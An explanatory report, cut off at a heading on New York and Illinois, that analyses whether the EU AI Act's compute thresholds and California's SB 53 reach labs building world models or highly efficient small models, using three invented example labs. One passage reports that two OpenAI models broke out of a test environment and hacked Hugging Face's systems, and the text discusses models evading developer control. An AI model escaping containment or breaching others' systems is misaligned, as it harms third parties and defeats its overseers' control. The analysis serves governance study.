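# Do AI safety rules built around large language models cover labs that take other approaches?

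## What are today's AI safety rules tied to, and which labs do not fit?

Governments and AI companies have written most of their safety rules for very capable AI since 2023, a period in which nearly all of the most capable general-purpose systems have been large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It learns to predict the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of text (pre-training), then train it further to follow instructions, use tools and work through problems. ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples, and almost all large language models use the same network design, the transformer.

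Some companies, called alternative-paradigm labs here, expect very capable AI to come mainly from something other than training ever larger language models, and they are trying to build it that way. A few of these labs train models that produce no language, and others hope to match the leading models at a small fraction of the cost. Both kinds of lab are an awkward fit for rules written with ChatGPT and its successors in mind.

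### Training compute

The most important of those rules depend on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Chip speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Chip speed would then be the car's speed.

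For a language model there is a standard estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter to improve the next prediction takes about four more.

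Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The model in the example would therefore need about 32,000 chip-weeks, or 1,000 chips for 32 weeks. Training would take longer in practice, because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

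The hardware count works for any kind of model. The formula needs more care because it assumes that a network uses every parameter once per token. It underestimates the arithmetic for a network that runs the same parameters many times on one problem, and overestimates it for a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. A video model has no words to count, but developers often cut video into patches that serve as tokens.

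There is also some disagreement over which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model. That reason is now weaker, because developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, a form of later training that rewards a model for good answers. The preamble to the EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

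### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators needed a measure that was available before training. Nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists, and by then someone may have released or stolen it. A developer can estimate training compute in advance from the planned size of the model and its data. Afterwards, an outsider such as the cloud company that rented out the chips can check the figure without learning how the model works. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts university groups and most small companies.

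Compute matters here because it is related to what a model can do. The evidence comes from scaling laws, which are regularities measured across many training runs. As developers increase compute along with parameters and data, a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly. Practical abilities also improve, but less evenly. The journal article gives the example of the language model GPT-3, whose early, smaller versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication. Performance then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

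So lawmakers drew lines. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies, and the two figures to keep in mind are 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in California. (A 2023 US executive order also used 10^26, but President Trump revoked it on entering office.)

Heim and Koessler defend training compute thresholds as an "initial filter", an easy way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. When a model crosses the threshold, the developer notifies the regulator and tests the model, and the results help determine which precautions to take. The threshold itself does not measure risk. Doctors similarly use age to decide whom to screen for bowel cancer, although being 50 does not mean someone has the disease and some people get it at 30. Heim and Koessler accept that the filter may catch some models that pose little danger and miss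 some that pose a lot, though they expect other kinds of regulation to cover some of those it misses.

Heim and Koessler argue that developers cannot easily dodge a compute threshold, because cutting compute generally produces a weaker model. But they make that argument for a given architecture and training algorithm. If an alternative-paradigm lab changes either one, the known scaling laws no longer predict how much ability each FLOP adds. It could be much more than in a language model, or much less, or the ability could be of a kind that has no bearing on severe harm.

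Heim and Koessler anticipate this in general terms. They write that other measures, such as direct tests of capability, become more relevant if scaling laws stop holding, and they suggest that the link between compute and risk might weaken gradually rather than abruptly. That seems a fair guess for steady improvements to a familiar design, but it is much less reliable for a company whose whole plan is to replace that design.

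### Rules that do not depend on compute

Compute thresholds are the core of the legal rules, but developers also face dangerous-capability tests. These check whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. Testers mostly give a model written questions and tasks, then grade what it writes or what it does on a computer by writing commands, so the method requires a model that can read and write.

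Voluntary commitments cover only the companies that make them, and most of those companies build large language models. Many leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy that states which capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Some have also made promises to governments.

A lab can therefore fall outside the rules for unrelated reasons. It may have used too little compute, its model may have no language for testers to work with, or the company may never have promised anything. A lab could easily be covered by one kind of rule but not the other two.

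### The other approaches

Two of the best-known alternative approaches are both called "world models", which causes confusion. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-founded the startup World Labs, calls the term one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today" in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). Broadly, a world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. Researchers disagree over what the prediction should consist of.

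**Latent world models** predict abstract internal representations instead of generating text or images. The leading company is AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which Yann LeCun started in Paris after 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun thinks large language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. The company reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

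Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* identifies AMI Labs' method as a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns a stretch of video or other sensor data into a list of numbers, called its representation. A second network predicts the representation of what comes next, and training reduces the difference between that prediction and the representation of what actually came next. The system never has to generate the scene itself. AMI Labs says on its website that much real-world sensor data is unpredictable, so approaches that try to generate it do not work well. For example, nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move, but a model that predicts representations can omit that detail. If the model also takes possible actions as input, it can compare the likely results of different plans. This fits LeCun's description of a world model as something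 that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions".

**Generated interactive worlds** are close to the opposite, because the picture is the product. World Labs is the main example. According to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the company's newest model accepts text, images, video and 3D data, and can build a scene from a single photograph and show it from any camera angle. In World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026), a research preview, users steer a camera through such scenes while a server streams up to 15 frames a second.

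Atlas differs less from language models than the label suggests. It is a transformer, and World Labs reports that its performance improves with more training compute and expects this to continue. If so, a regulator could infer something from training compute about how well a future version of Atlas will render a scene. It is much less clear that the regulator could infer anything about the risk of severe harm.

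World Labs is also no longer an independent startup. In September, Oreskovic's *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li* (2026) reported that AMD was buying it for $8.2 billion, and in November, Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) confirmed that the deal had closed.

**Small recursive reasoning models** repeatedly apply the same small network to their own intermediate result, refining an answer before giving it. Sapient Intelligence, a startup in Singapore, published one in 2025 with 27 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading language model. It did well on hard Sudoku puzzles, mazes and abstract visual puzzles, but its developers trained it separately for each type of task, so it was not a general assistant.

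**Efficient non-transformer models** are designed to need less computation than transformers. A standard transformer compares each token with all the tokens before it, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Liquid AI, a company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replaces most of those comparisons with simpler operations that use only nearby tokens. Its models are small enough to run on phones and laptops.

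**Diffusion language models** start with a rough or blanked-out version of a whole passage and improve many tokens at once over several rounds. This can make them much faster than ordinary language models, which produce one token after another. Inception, a Californian startup, sells diffusion language models.

Liquid AI's and Inception's models still take in and produce language, so a tester can ask them the same questions as ChatGPT, and a lawyer would have little reason to treat them as a separate category. Any problem they raise for the rules would come from their efficiency, since a very efficient model might be highly capable while staying below a compute threshold. The mismatch between the rules and AMI Labs' approach is much more basic.

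### Three invented labs

The three labs below are invented because real companies make poor test cases. One reason is that real companies change quickly. World Labs belonged to AMD less than three months after announcing Atlas. The invented labs' compute figures include the main training run and all training before and after it, so the dispute about what to count does not affect them.

| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
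|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Latent world model | Language model | Interactive video model |
| Training compute | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^22 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Output | No text | Text, at the level of the best public models | Video that users steer, from a text prompt |
| On the market | Nothing released | Sells access | Sells in the EU |
| Yearly revenue | None | $5 million | $50 million |

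Lab A trains on the scale of the largest developers but has released nothing to the public. Its training run would have taken about 20,000 A100 chips a year at their rated speed, which puts it well above both the European and Californian compute thresholds. Its model cannot answer questions about pathogens or write code. The model may be an example of Heim and Koessler's high-compute model of little concern, or it may be dangerous in a way that current tests would miss.

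No company has publicly shown anything like Lab B. Its training compute is about 1/200 of the EU threshold. By the formula, training a model with 2 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens takes about that much compute (4.8 × 10^22 FLOP), which some 265 A100s could supply in a week. In GPT-3's day, this was just above the scale at which models began to beat chance at arithmetic. If a lab like B appears, it would be the clearest example of compute failing as a filter.

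Lab C is an ordinary business and, of the three labs, the most like an existing company. Its model used a fifth of the EU's compute figure, and its customers want games and film sets. The main difficulty is deciding whether a model that does little except turn typed requests into videos counts as general-purpose.

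## When does the EU AI Act reach a lab that does not build large language models?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, came into force in August 2024. It applies to companies that supply AI in the EU, wherever they are based. According to *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), the first draft had no special rules for general-purpose models. It set duties according to each AI system's particular purpose, such as running industrial machinery or helping judges. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the EU was still considering the draft. ChatGPT had no particular purpose, and other companies could build products on its underlying model, so lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose AI models.

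Those rules have two tiers. Any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is also a systemic-risk model, the company must test it, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Only the upper tier has much to do with the dangers that compute thresholds exist to catch. (Other parts of the Act cover high-risk uses and AI inside regulated products.)

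In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains how it interprets the Act's definitions. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But only the Commission enforces this part of the Act, and it has said it will follow the guidelines when doing so.

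### Is the model general-purpose?

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. Nothing in that definition requires language. It is also vague, and the European Commission decided that it could not draw up a precise list of tasks that a model must perform. Instead it adopted an indicator with two parts, both of which a model must meet:

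- more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute
- the ability to generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text.

The compute figure comes from a passage in the Act's preamble, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission estimated the compute used to train eight models of roughly that size at between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

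The guidelines single out language because a model that can use it can also reason, retain what it has learned and communicate with people. The Commission thinks no other kind of output gives a model so many abilities. Models that make images or video usually have a narrower range, but the Commission includes them because users can ask for almost any picture and put the results to many uses. This view fits the models on sale in 2025, but it is less convincing as a prediction, because companies like AMI Labs are trying to show that a system can learn to reason and plan from something other than text.

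The guidelines also give examples of models that fall outside the category, including one trained with 10^24 FLOP specifically to model weather patterns or physical systems and another trained with the same compute to play chess or video games. Neither produces any of the listed outputs, and the Commission says that a narrow range of tasks would confirm that they are not general-purpose. A speech transcription model trained with the same compute does produce text, but it also falls outside the category if transcription is all it does well.

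The indicator can therefore misclassify a model, and the guidelines allow for exceptions. A model that meets the indicator but can do only a few things is not general-purpose, while one that fails it but performs a wide range of distinct tasks is general-purpose.

Lab C's video model meets both parts, with 20 times the required compute. Lab C could still argue that making video is a single task, and cite the Commission's example of a music generator, which falls outside the category if it can only turn prompts into music. That argument would probably fail, because the Commission says in its guidelines that text-to-video models can produce a wide range of visual outputs suited to many distinct tasks, and it does not say this about music.

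Lab B's model used half the 10^23 FLOP that the indicator requires. But it writes as well as the best public models, so if those are general-purpose, Lab B's is too. The exception for unusually general models therefore applies.

Lab A's training compute is 2,000 times the figure in the indicator, but its model generates no language, images or video, so Lab A is covered only if the Commission treats the model as an exception. The guidelines' example of a model of physical systems looks similar, but that model is trained specifically for that job and limited to a narrow set of tasks. Suppose Lab A's model can plan actions for a robot arm, a delivery van and a chemical plant. The better test is what people can do with its predictions, and on that reading a sufficiently versatile world model would be general-purpose. Lab A could argue that its model does only one thing, which is to predict what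 happens next, but by that reasoning so does a language model, since it only predicts the next token. Still, the guidelines describe such cases as exceptional, and they leave Lab A plenty of room to disagree.

The Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold applies only to general-purpose AI models. If Lab A's model is not one, its 2 × 10^26 FLOP has no effect under these rules, and using more compute would not change that.

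### Is the model on the market?

The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. The European Commission's examples include supplying the model as a download, in a phone app, through a chatbot on a website, or through an interface that lets other companies' software use it.

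A model also counts as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. If Lab A used its model to run warehouse robots for a paying customer in Rotterdam, the model would count even if Lab A had never released it. If its staff used the model only to help design the next one, that would probably still count as research. This is a significant gap in the Act's coverage, because automated AI research is one of the abilities that dangerous-capability tests are designed to detect.

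Labs that build language models also benefit from the research exclusion. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the breach fell into a murky area for enforcement, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. But OpenAI also sells models in the EU, so it already has duties there and regular dealings with the Commission, while Lab A has neither.

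The exclusion is narrower for a company that intends to sell its model. A developer that expects its general-purpose AI model to cross 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing this, which can be before training begins. The Commission also treats a model's life as starting with the main pre-training run, and it expects the developer of a systemic-risk model to assess risks throughout that life. So a lab training a model for a European launch has to consider the Act before the launch. A lab with no plans to release anything seems able to stay outside the Act indefinitely.

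### Does the model pose systemic risk?

A general-purpose AI model enters the upper tier automatically, and the duties begin, as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission treats this as a threshold that rises as the leading models improve.

The Act presumes that any general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The developer can try to show otherwise, for example with test results or forecasts, but it has to supply the evidence and must carry out the upper-tier duties while the Commission decides. It cannot rebut the presumption by pointing to its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model that needs safeguards against systemic risk still poses systemic risk.

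The Commission can also designate a model, whatever its training compute, if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include benchmark results and how widely people use the model. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The panel held its first meeting shortly before the European Commission published *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* in August 2026. A company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and with new reasons.

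If Lab A put its model on the EU market and the Commission considered it general-purpose, the presumption would apply, since the model's compute is 20 times the threshold. Lab A would then have a decent argument against the presumption, because its model cannot write software or answer questions about chemistry, as the most advanced models can. The Commission might accept this argument even if Lab A's model could do things in the physical world that no language model can. It is unclear what "match or exceed" means for two models whose abilities barely overlap, and the guidelines do not address it. Under the guidelines, the Commission will also consider how far a model is above the threshold, which would count against Lab A. Even if the Commission accepted the argument, it could later designate the model.

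Lab C's model is below the threshold and cannot do most of what the leading models do. The Commission could designate it only by finding that its impact was equivalent to theirs, which seems very unlikely for a company with $50 million in revenue that sells to game and film studios.

Lab B's model is far below the compute threshold, so the Act does not presume that it has high-impact capabilities. But a model can have such capabilities under the Act without reaching the threshold. If the best public models are the most advanced ones, a model that matches them is a systemic-risk model, however little compute it took to train.

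### Who has to tell the Commission?

Lab B does not have to notify the European Commission. The duty arises when a model meets "a requirement leading to the presumption" of high-impact capabilities, not merely when it has those capabilities. A footnote in the guidelines lists two such requirements. One is the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The other applies to a company that substantially modifies someone else's systemic-risk model, which generally means using more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The Commission states that these are the only two until it adopts further legislation.

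As a result, Lab B would owe all the upper-tier duties except the duty to alert the Commission. It might not realise that it owed them, because the guidelines leave it to later legislation to set the tests for whether a model matches the most advanced ones. The start date could also be disputed, because the duties start when the model reaches the required level if it is classified by capability, but when the Commission informs the company if it is designated.

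How much this gap matters depends on how visible the lab is. Lab B sells access to its model, so customers and independent testers would probably notice within days that it is as good as the best on the market. The gap is more worrying for a lab that sells to a few clients and publishes no test results.

The rules for counting compute make a small total even less informative. Under the guidelines, developers need not count compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as compute used for research that leads to more efficient training techniques. Such research may be most of an alternative-paradigm lab's work. Lab B could have run thousands of experiments before finding a method that needed only 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and the compute used in those experiments would not count toward the total.

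In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to reproduce the behaviour of a large "teacher". The compute used to generate private training data with the teacher counts towards the student's total, but the compute used to train the teacher does not. If the same company makes both models, the European Commission treats the student as part of the original model's lifecycle, so the duties carry over. They do not carry over automatically if a different company makes the student. Meyers and colleagues point out that the student is likely to inherit the teacher's risks, so in that case the threshold would miss a model that it ought to catch. Outsiders might be unable to tell whether a lab had distilled a competitor's model or discovered a new paradigm.

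### The result for each lab

| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose? | Disputable | Yes, as an exception | Very probably |
| On the EU market? | No | Yes, if it has customers there | Yes |
| Systemic-risk model? | No, while it stays in research | Yes, because of its capabilities | No |
| Must it notify the Commission? | Only if the model is general-purpose and heading for the EU market | No | No |
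| Duties now | None | Both tiers | Lower tier only |

The Act applies most clearly to Lab C, which is probably the least dangerous of the three. Lab C's obligations are mostly paperwork. Meyers and colleagues note that the general-purpose rules do not require a developer in the lower tier to report serious incidents, even if people die because of a product built on its model.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for the largest developers. For Lab B, the maximum is €15 million, more than three times its yearly revenue, so a fine could put a small company out of business if it wrongly assumed it was below the threshold.

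### Should the rules depend on compute at all?

The European argument over these thresholds is largely about technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technical method over another that does the same job. Meyers and colleagues wrote their paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project, though according to the paper they bear no responsibility for its contents.

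They think the Act began well. Its definition of an AI system covers software that follows logical rules as well as software that learns from examples or by trial and error, and its definition of a general-purpose AI model is also mostly neutral. In their view, the 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP figures break with that approach. They compare the problem to EU telecoms law, which for years imposed obligations on traditional phone companies but not on internet calling services such as Skype, although customers often used the two for the same purpose. The EU eventually changed the definition.

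Their main concern is small models that perform nearly as well as large ones, which is Lab B's situation. For Lab A, the list of outputs departs further from neutrality than the compute figure does. The operations used to train a world model can be counted, but the requirement for language, images or video keeps Lab A's model out of the indicator.

Meyers and colleagues mention the number of users as an alternative. It is neutral between technologies, easier to measure than compute and harder to manipulate, and it reflects the idea that risk grows with the number of people exposed. It makes sense for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice but works poorly for the severe harms at issue here, because a single user could build a biological weapon. It would also do little about the three labs, since Lab A has no users and Labs B and C are unlikely to have very many.

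A more promising idea in the same paper is that the compute threshold should matter less as officials gain experience in judging models directly. There are few enough leading developers for a regulator to look at each one. Direct review would deal with Lab B, but it would help with Lab A only if someone knew how to test a model like Lab A's.

The Commission has also taken outside advice on the threshold. Its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, published six external studies on general-purpose AI in 2025, including proposals for identifying very capable models by their test results or their reach. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, including Lennart Heim of Heim and Koessler) recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose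 no systemic risk. The new threshold would aim to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The study also suggests reviewing the figure twice a year and possibly tying it to the largest known training runs, for example at a tenth of their compute.

Erben and colleagues recognise that developers need less compute for the same capability as methods improve, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But society may learn to cope with abilities that were once dangerous, and a regulator can examine only a limited number of models, which are both reasons not to lower it.

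None of this would change much for the three labs. Lab A would also exceed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. To cover Lab B, the Commission would have to set the threshold below 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which would also cover all eight small models it examined when choosing the 10^23 figure. The Act would then presume that a model with a billion parameters was as capable as the best in the world.

Erben and colleagues accept that the threshold will miss some models, and they rely on designation to make up for it. They also propose investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, which could help officials decide where to look. This check is meant to catch companies that underreport, but it would also flag an honest lab with a much more efficient method. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, could get the figures it needs. According to the European Commission,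 a developer's technical documentation must cover computational resources, and the office can ask to see it. Developers of some free, open-source models are exempt from that requirement, but Lab B charges for access.

The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in an April 2026 copy of the European Commission's FAQ. When the Commission announced in August 2026 that enforcement had begun, it mentioned neither a new figure nor any designated model. It has had the power to designate models since August 2025, but it is unclear whether it had designated any, or changed the threshold, by December 2026.

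### Who would notice an unusual lab?

Lab B does not have to come forward, so enforcing the Act against it depends on officials finding it. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in May 2026, according to the European Commission, but they were spread over six units, some of which have other jobs, such as promoting AI research. In July, Stan put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people.

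*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) then reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If they had all joined the same unit immediately, it would have had about 74 staff. But Uuk cites a late-September New York Times report that gives only about 40 for the AI safety unit. The new staff may not have started by then, or they may work elsewhere in the office. About 40 is the safer estimate of how many people would have to understand a model like Lab A's.

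Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the AI Office as significantly under-resourced for its mandate and cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Since 2 August 2026 these officials have been able to demand information, run their own evaluations of a model, order a company to withdraw it from the market and impose fines. In the first reported use of these powers, by early September, the Commission asked selected developers of the most advanced models, which it did not name, about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Starting with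 the companies whose models have already caused trouble is sensible when the officials have so few staff, but it leaves them little time to look into a startup with an unfamiliar design.

The Commission could also learn about such a startup from an alert by the Scientific Panel, or through a secure channel that the AI Office has opened for people who work with AI developers to report possible violations of the Act. An employee of Lab B could use the channel to report that the company had skipped its safety tests. An employee of Lab A who thought its model was dangerous could also write in, but there would be no violation to report as long as the model stayed in research.

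## Would US state laws and other national rules reach such a lab?

The United States has no national law like the EU AI Act, but three states have passed laws on the most capable AI models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study by the American Enterprise Institute, lists them as California, New York and Illinois. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow on 1 January 2027.

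Congress could preempt all three, meaning override them with a federal law, but it does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They then introduced a bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it in committee in September. Senators were negotiating a separate bill that month but had published no text.

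President Trump cannot repeal a state law himself, but in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the federal government as actively opposed to state regulation of frontier AI. So a court might later strike down one of these laws, but a lab in California has to follow that state's law now.

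### What California's law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

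The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The wording does not mention generating synthetic training data, which the EU counts. It is also unclear whether a company that adapts someone else's model must add the compute used to train the original. Integer operations count too, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by training with whole numbers.

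A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The $1 billion that AMI Labs reportedly raised would not count because investment is not revenue, but a parent company's sales would. If World Labs trained a frontier model, it would immediately be a large frontier developer because it belongs to AMD.

| | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
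|---|---|---|
| At all times | Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk; protect whistleblowers | Also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year; let safety staff report concerns anonymously |
| On releasing a model | Publish a short report on its intended uses, restrictions, languages and types of output | Also summarise the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
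| While using a model internally | No regular reports | Send the state summaries of any risk assessments, normally every three months |
| After a critical safety incident | Report it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Same |
| Maximum fine under SB 53 | None | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It requires large developers to explain how they look for dangerous capabilities and what they do about them, and then to follow the practices they describe. Even these developers do not have to pass any particular test.

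The law concerns catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

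Most of this definition could apply to a model without language. A robot can injure people, and a model that controls robots could evade control. An ordinary malfunction is harder to fit into the definition. Suppose Lab A's model misjudged the pressure in a chemical tank and the explosion killed 60 people. Nobody would have built a weapon or committed murder, and the model probably would not have "evaded" anyone. Lab A might still have to report the explosion, because SB 53 counts a loss of control that causes death or injury as a critical safety incident and does not define loss of control.

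### What lawmakers removed

SB 53 followed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models that took 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train, and it would have created a state board that could update its scope. In his veto message, Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the same compute threshold but did not create a board.

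SB 53 also became narrower on its way through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, describes a version that covered all of a large developer's foundation models, including small ones, and let the state's Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), for a September hearing, lists both among the provisions lawmakers had removed to satisfy the bill's opponents. Lawmakers had also dropped independent audits due to start in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

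The original bill would not have covered a lab like Lab B, even though it included a rule for smaller models. That rule applied only to large developers, such as OpenAI and Google, and a company became a large developer only by training at least one model above 10^26 FLOP. The Attorney General could not have added Lab B either, because the July version prohibited including "less well-resourced developers" unless the legislature passed another law. If such developers seemed likely to create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to send the legislature a proposal promptly. That duty would have been useful, but it has also been removed.

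The revenue requirement made more difference to alternative-paradigm labs. In the July version that reached the committee, compute alone made a company a large developer, so a lab with Lab A's compute and no income would have had to publish a safety protocol if its model was a foundation model. The committee proposed a $100 million revenue requirement to protect startups, and lawmakers later raised it to $500 million.

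In place of the Attorney General's power, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the legislature every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027. It is unclear whether the department had begun work on them by early December 2026.

The department must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It could suggest judging whether a developer is "well-resourced" by its funding instead of its revenue, which might bring in Lab A, or adding a capability test, which would bring in Lab B. But it must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold does well on all three criteria, but a capability test would make it hard for developers to tell before training whether they are covered. The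 department is not required to review the definition of foundation model, which decides Lab A's case.

### Labs A, B and C under SB 53

**Lab A** has used twice the threshold compute. If its latent world model is a foundation model, Lab A became a frontier developer when it started training, because SB 53, unlike the EU AI Act, does not depend on whether a model is on the market.

Video of many places and activities would surely be a broad data set, whereas sensor readings from one kind of factory might not be. A model that can plan for a robot arm, a van and a chemical plant also seems adaptable to distinctive tasks. "Generality of output" is harder to assess, because the model produces only lists of numbers that describe predicted situations, which Lab A could call a single, narrow kind of output.

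The law's wording weakens that argument. It defines an AI model by outputs that can "influence physical or virtual environments", which fits a model that plans for machines at least as well as it fits a chatbot. Courts must also interpret the law liberally, in line with its purposes. In Lab A's favour, the four examples of frontier models in the Assembly committee's September analysis, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, are all language models. A court would probably still treat a sufficiently versatile world model as a foundation model. SB 53 gives no state agency the power to settle the question by regulation.

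Losing that argument would have very little effect on Lab A at present. It would not need a transparency report, because it has released nothing, or a safety framework, because it has no revenue. It would have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no fine for a frontier developer of its size that fails to do so.

Lab A would also have to let certain employees warn the authorities about a serious danger. This could be its most useful duty, since the equivalent employee in Europe may have no violation to report. However, the new protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and a lab that thinks its model is harmless may not have any such employees. Its other staff would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

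SB 53 does not cover **Lab B** at all. The lab's training compute is 1/2,000 of the law's threshold, and SB 53 has no equivalent of the European Commission's power of designation. Lab B could train its next model with 1,000 times as much compute and still reach only half the Californian threshold, although it would be well over the European one.

Under SB 53, members of the public can report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the law defines these as incidents involving a frontier model. A customer who saw Lab B's model escape its developer's control therefore could not report it as one. General criminal and liability law would still apply after someone was hurt.

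California's lawmakers knew about this gap. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Waiting is a reasonable way to avoid burdening startups if dangerous capability arrives gradually and legislators can see it coming, but it is a poor plan for a lab that makes a sudden discovery.

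**Lab C** is also outside the law. Its video model may well be a foundation model, but training it took only a fiftieth of the threshold amount of compute. This is nearly the reverse of the EU, where Labs B and C already have duties and Lab A has none.

### New York and Illinois

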